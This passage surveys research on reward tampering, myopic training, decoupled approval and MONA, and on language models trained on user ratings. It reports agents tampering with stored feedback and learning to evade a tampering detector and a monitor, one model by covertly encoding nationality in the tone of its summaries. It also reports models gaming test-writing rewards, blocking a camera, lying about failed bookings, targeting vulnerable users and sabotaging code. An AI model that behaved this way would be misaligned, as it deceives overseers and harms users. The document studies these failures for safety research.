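Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the present step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and agents did so when trained by a simple method with γ set to 0. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many of the agents cooperated. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate earned more over time, so population-based training selected them.

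Q-learning with γ set to 0 and no outer process also failed in three of five runs, where the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the agent's tendency to repeat its moves. It mostly observes cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −1/2, so its averages make cooperating look about as good as defecting.

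In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the small tests but not in the recommender.

### Asking about one action and taking another

If a myopic agent can tamper with its feedback in a single step, it still has a reason to. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, address this by separating the action that the agent takes from the action that a supervisor scores. At each step:

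1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, an action a to take and an action k to ask about.
2. It takes a, and the supervisor scores k by how desirable it is overall, including its later consequences.
3. The training algorithm uses the score to change the probability of k, and leaves a out of the update.

In the version based on policy gradients, a standard family of training methods, the third step is

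θ_new = θ + α × d × ∇ log π(k | s)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the size of the update, d is the score the agent receives, and the last term is the direction of change that makes k more likely in situation s.

Suppose the supervisor gives honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. The agent currently works honestly half the time and tampers the other half.

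| Action being scored | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with separate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + ½ × 10 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points. With separate actions, the extra points from tampering are added equally to both answers, so honest work keeps its 1-point advantage. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as if tampering were impossible, provided that tampering adds the same amount whatever the question.

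They consider that condition too strong for many real situations. An action can be "self-aggrandizing", meaning that it raises its own score in particular. For example, showing Bob conspiracy content makes him approve of it. Suppose a recommender shows it with probability p and then asks Bob to score one of the two options. On average he gives the content 200p − 100 and being left alone 10 − 110p. The content scores higher once p is above about 0.35, so separate actions protect Bob only if the recommender rarely shows him such content to begin with. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that their guarantee could still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

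The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback is ever more than 10 away from the true value.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
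|---|---|---|
| Standard, from rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Separate actions, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Separate actions, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, from rewards the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Most of the improvement over standard training came with myopic approval, before the actions were separated. The approval signal also carried information about the future that ordinary rewards lack, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of myopia. The myopic approval agents tampered with blocks they came across on their way to the apples, but didn't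 go looking for blocks.

Penalising an agent when the detector catches it tampering can teach it to evade the detector. The detector caught a standard agent, trained without it, in 98% of episodes. The agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

The experiment gave the method an unusually good supervisor. A neural network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval scores over roughly 100 million steps. A person could not give that many scores, and might find it hard to judge actions whose results nobody sees.

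### One step at a time under a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same combination of short-sighted training and far-sighted approval to language models. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent chooses each action to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

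Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent would therefore have no reason to stop its overseer from changing the rewards for later steps, though it would still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each.

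In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how much of the task they cover. The ordinary model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The ordinary model's tests set the standard for judging its code, much as the child's question determines its career.

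In the second setting, a model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the right decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. The ordinary model rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an English applicant with identical figures. The MONA model got about the best score available without using nationality.

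The third is a gridworld where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box, then push both in and earn 2, less 0.01 for each move. Agents with long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the overseer's estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long.

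The basis for the overseer's approval matters as much as the horizon. In another version of the loan task, the overseer gave each summary to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and scored it by how well the resulting decision turned out. The summaries again carried hidden information about nationality, even though training was still myopic. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible beforehand, because approval based on results rewards the agent for whatever produced them. Krueger and colleagues' experiment suggests a similar danger if developers train several MONA models and keep the one with the best results, since that selection also depends on what happens after the present step.

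MONA can't prevent misbehaviour that fits into one step, such as writing code that simply lists the expected answers to the tests. It also lowers performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer who thought it was a blunder wouldn't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer check.

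### Language models trained on their users' ratings

The clickbait example shows that influence can benefit an agent within a single step, and language models can learn this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

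The model learned to tell users their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It also learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to encourage users who wanted to do harmful things, such as take drugs. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, meaning that these users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions, and it gave them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

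Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of each training round. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and talk users out of travelling instead.

The study used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some behaved unrealistically. A milder form of the problem later appeared with real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests before release. The incident supports the claim that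 user ratings can reward flattery outside a simulation, but it isn't evidence that the model singled out vulnerable people.

These results also show that a short planning horizon does not rule out harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues saw such behaviour with horizons of only one or two steps. Extending the horizon to as many as ten steps did not significantly increase it, which they attribute to unstable training.

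### Whether a trained system aims at its reward

The theory of Armstrong and colleagues describes an agent that has beliefs about its reward function and plans to maximise it. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that systems trained by reinforcement learning work this way. Reward changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to rewarded actions. A robot rewarded for tidying might come to care about tidy rooms, or just acquire a habit of picking things up. It need not have any concept of reward, and if it never tampers during training, reward won't strengthen tampering.

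Some evidence fits this objection. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's signal in the loan task, so that the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, and instead conveyed it covertly through the tone of the summary. They think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality, so it rarely tried doing so. A planner that knew its reward and maximised it would have stated the nationality openly.

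Williams and colleagues also had their trained models write out their reasoning. The models nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They rarely gave openly harmful motives. This is weak evidence of the models' aims, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

Training can favour actions that influence feedback whether or not the resulting policy represents feedback as a goal, so one can accept the objection and still worry about steering. The gridworld robot that asked its mother a pointless question, for example, had no beliefs about its reward, only a table of numbers that Q-learning had adjusted. Uesato and colleagues therefore analyse which way each update moves the policy, without assuming that the policy maximises anything.

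A stronger reply is that a system trained on many tasks may come to aim at reward after all, since working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. But an agent's goal can also come from something other than its reward. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent supplied it. That account doesn't show whether the agents valued reward.

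Experiments suggest that the same rewards can produce different aims. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on real coding tasks that they could cheat on. The models learned to cheat, and some then behaved badly in other settings, for instance by trying to sabotage research code. When the instructions during training presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference in behaviour.

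How well the theory fits a system depends on how the system is built. It fits best when a program explicitly infers a reward function and plans with it, as the Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* does. For a language model trained on ratings, the theory shows which kinds of influence would raise the score. Whether the model learns them depends on the training algorithm and on which behaviours the model happens to produce. Once training stops, ratings no longer change the model, and the theory predicts steering only if the model has learned to pursue its reward or something close to it.

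Levine calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure in an AI system. In the meantime, researchers can look for steering in how systems behave. They could let a trained model give up a little performance on its present task to choose which of two graders scores its later work, and vary which grader is easier to please. A model that kept giving up performance to get the easier grader, even when told that the stricter one was more accurate, would be steering, as the child does when it asks its mother.
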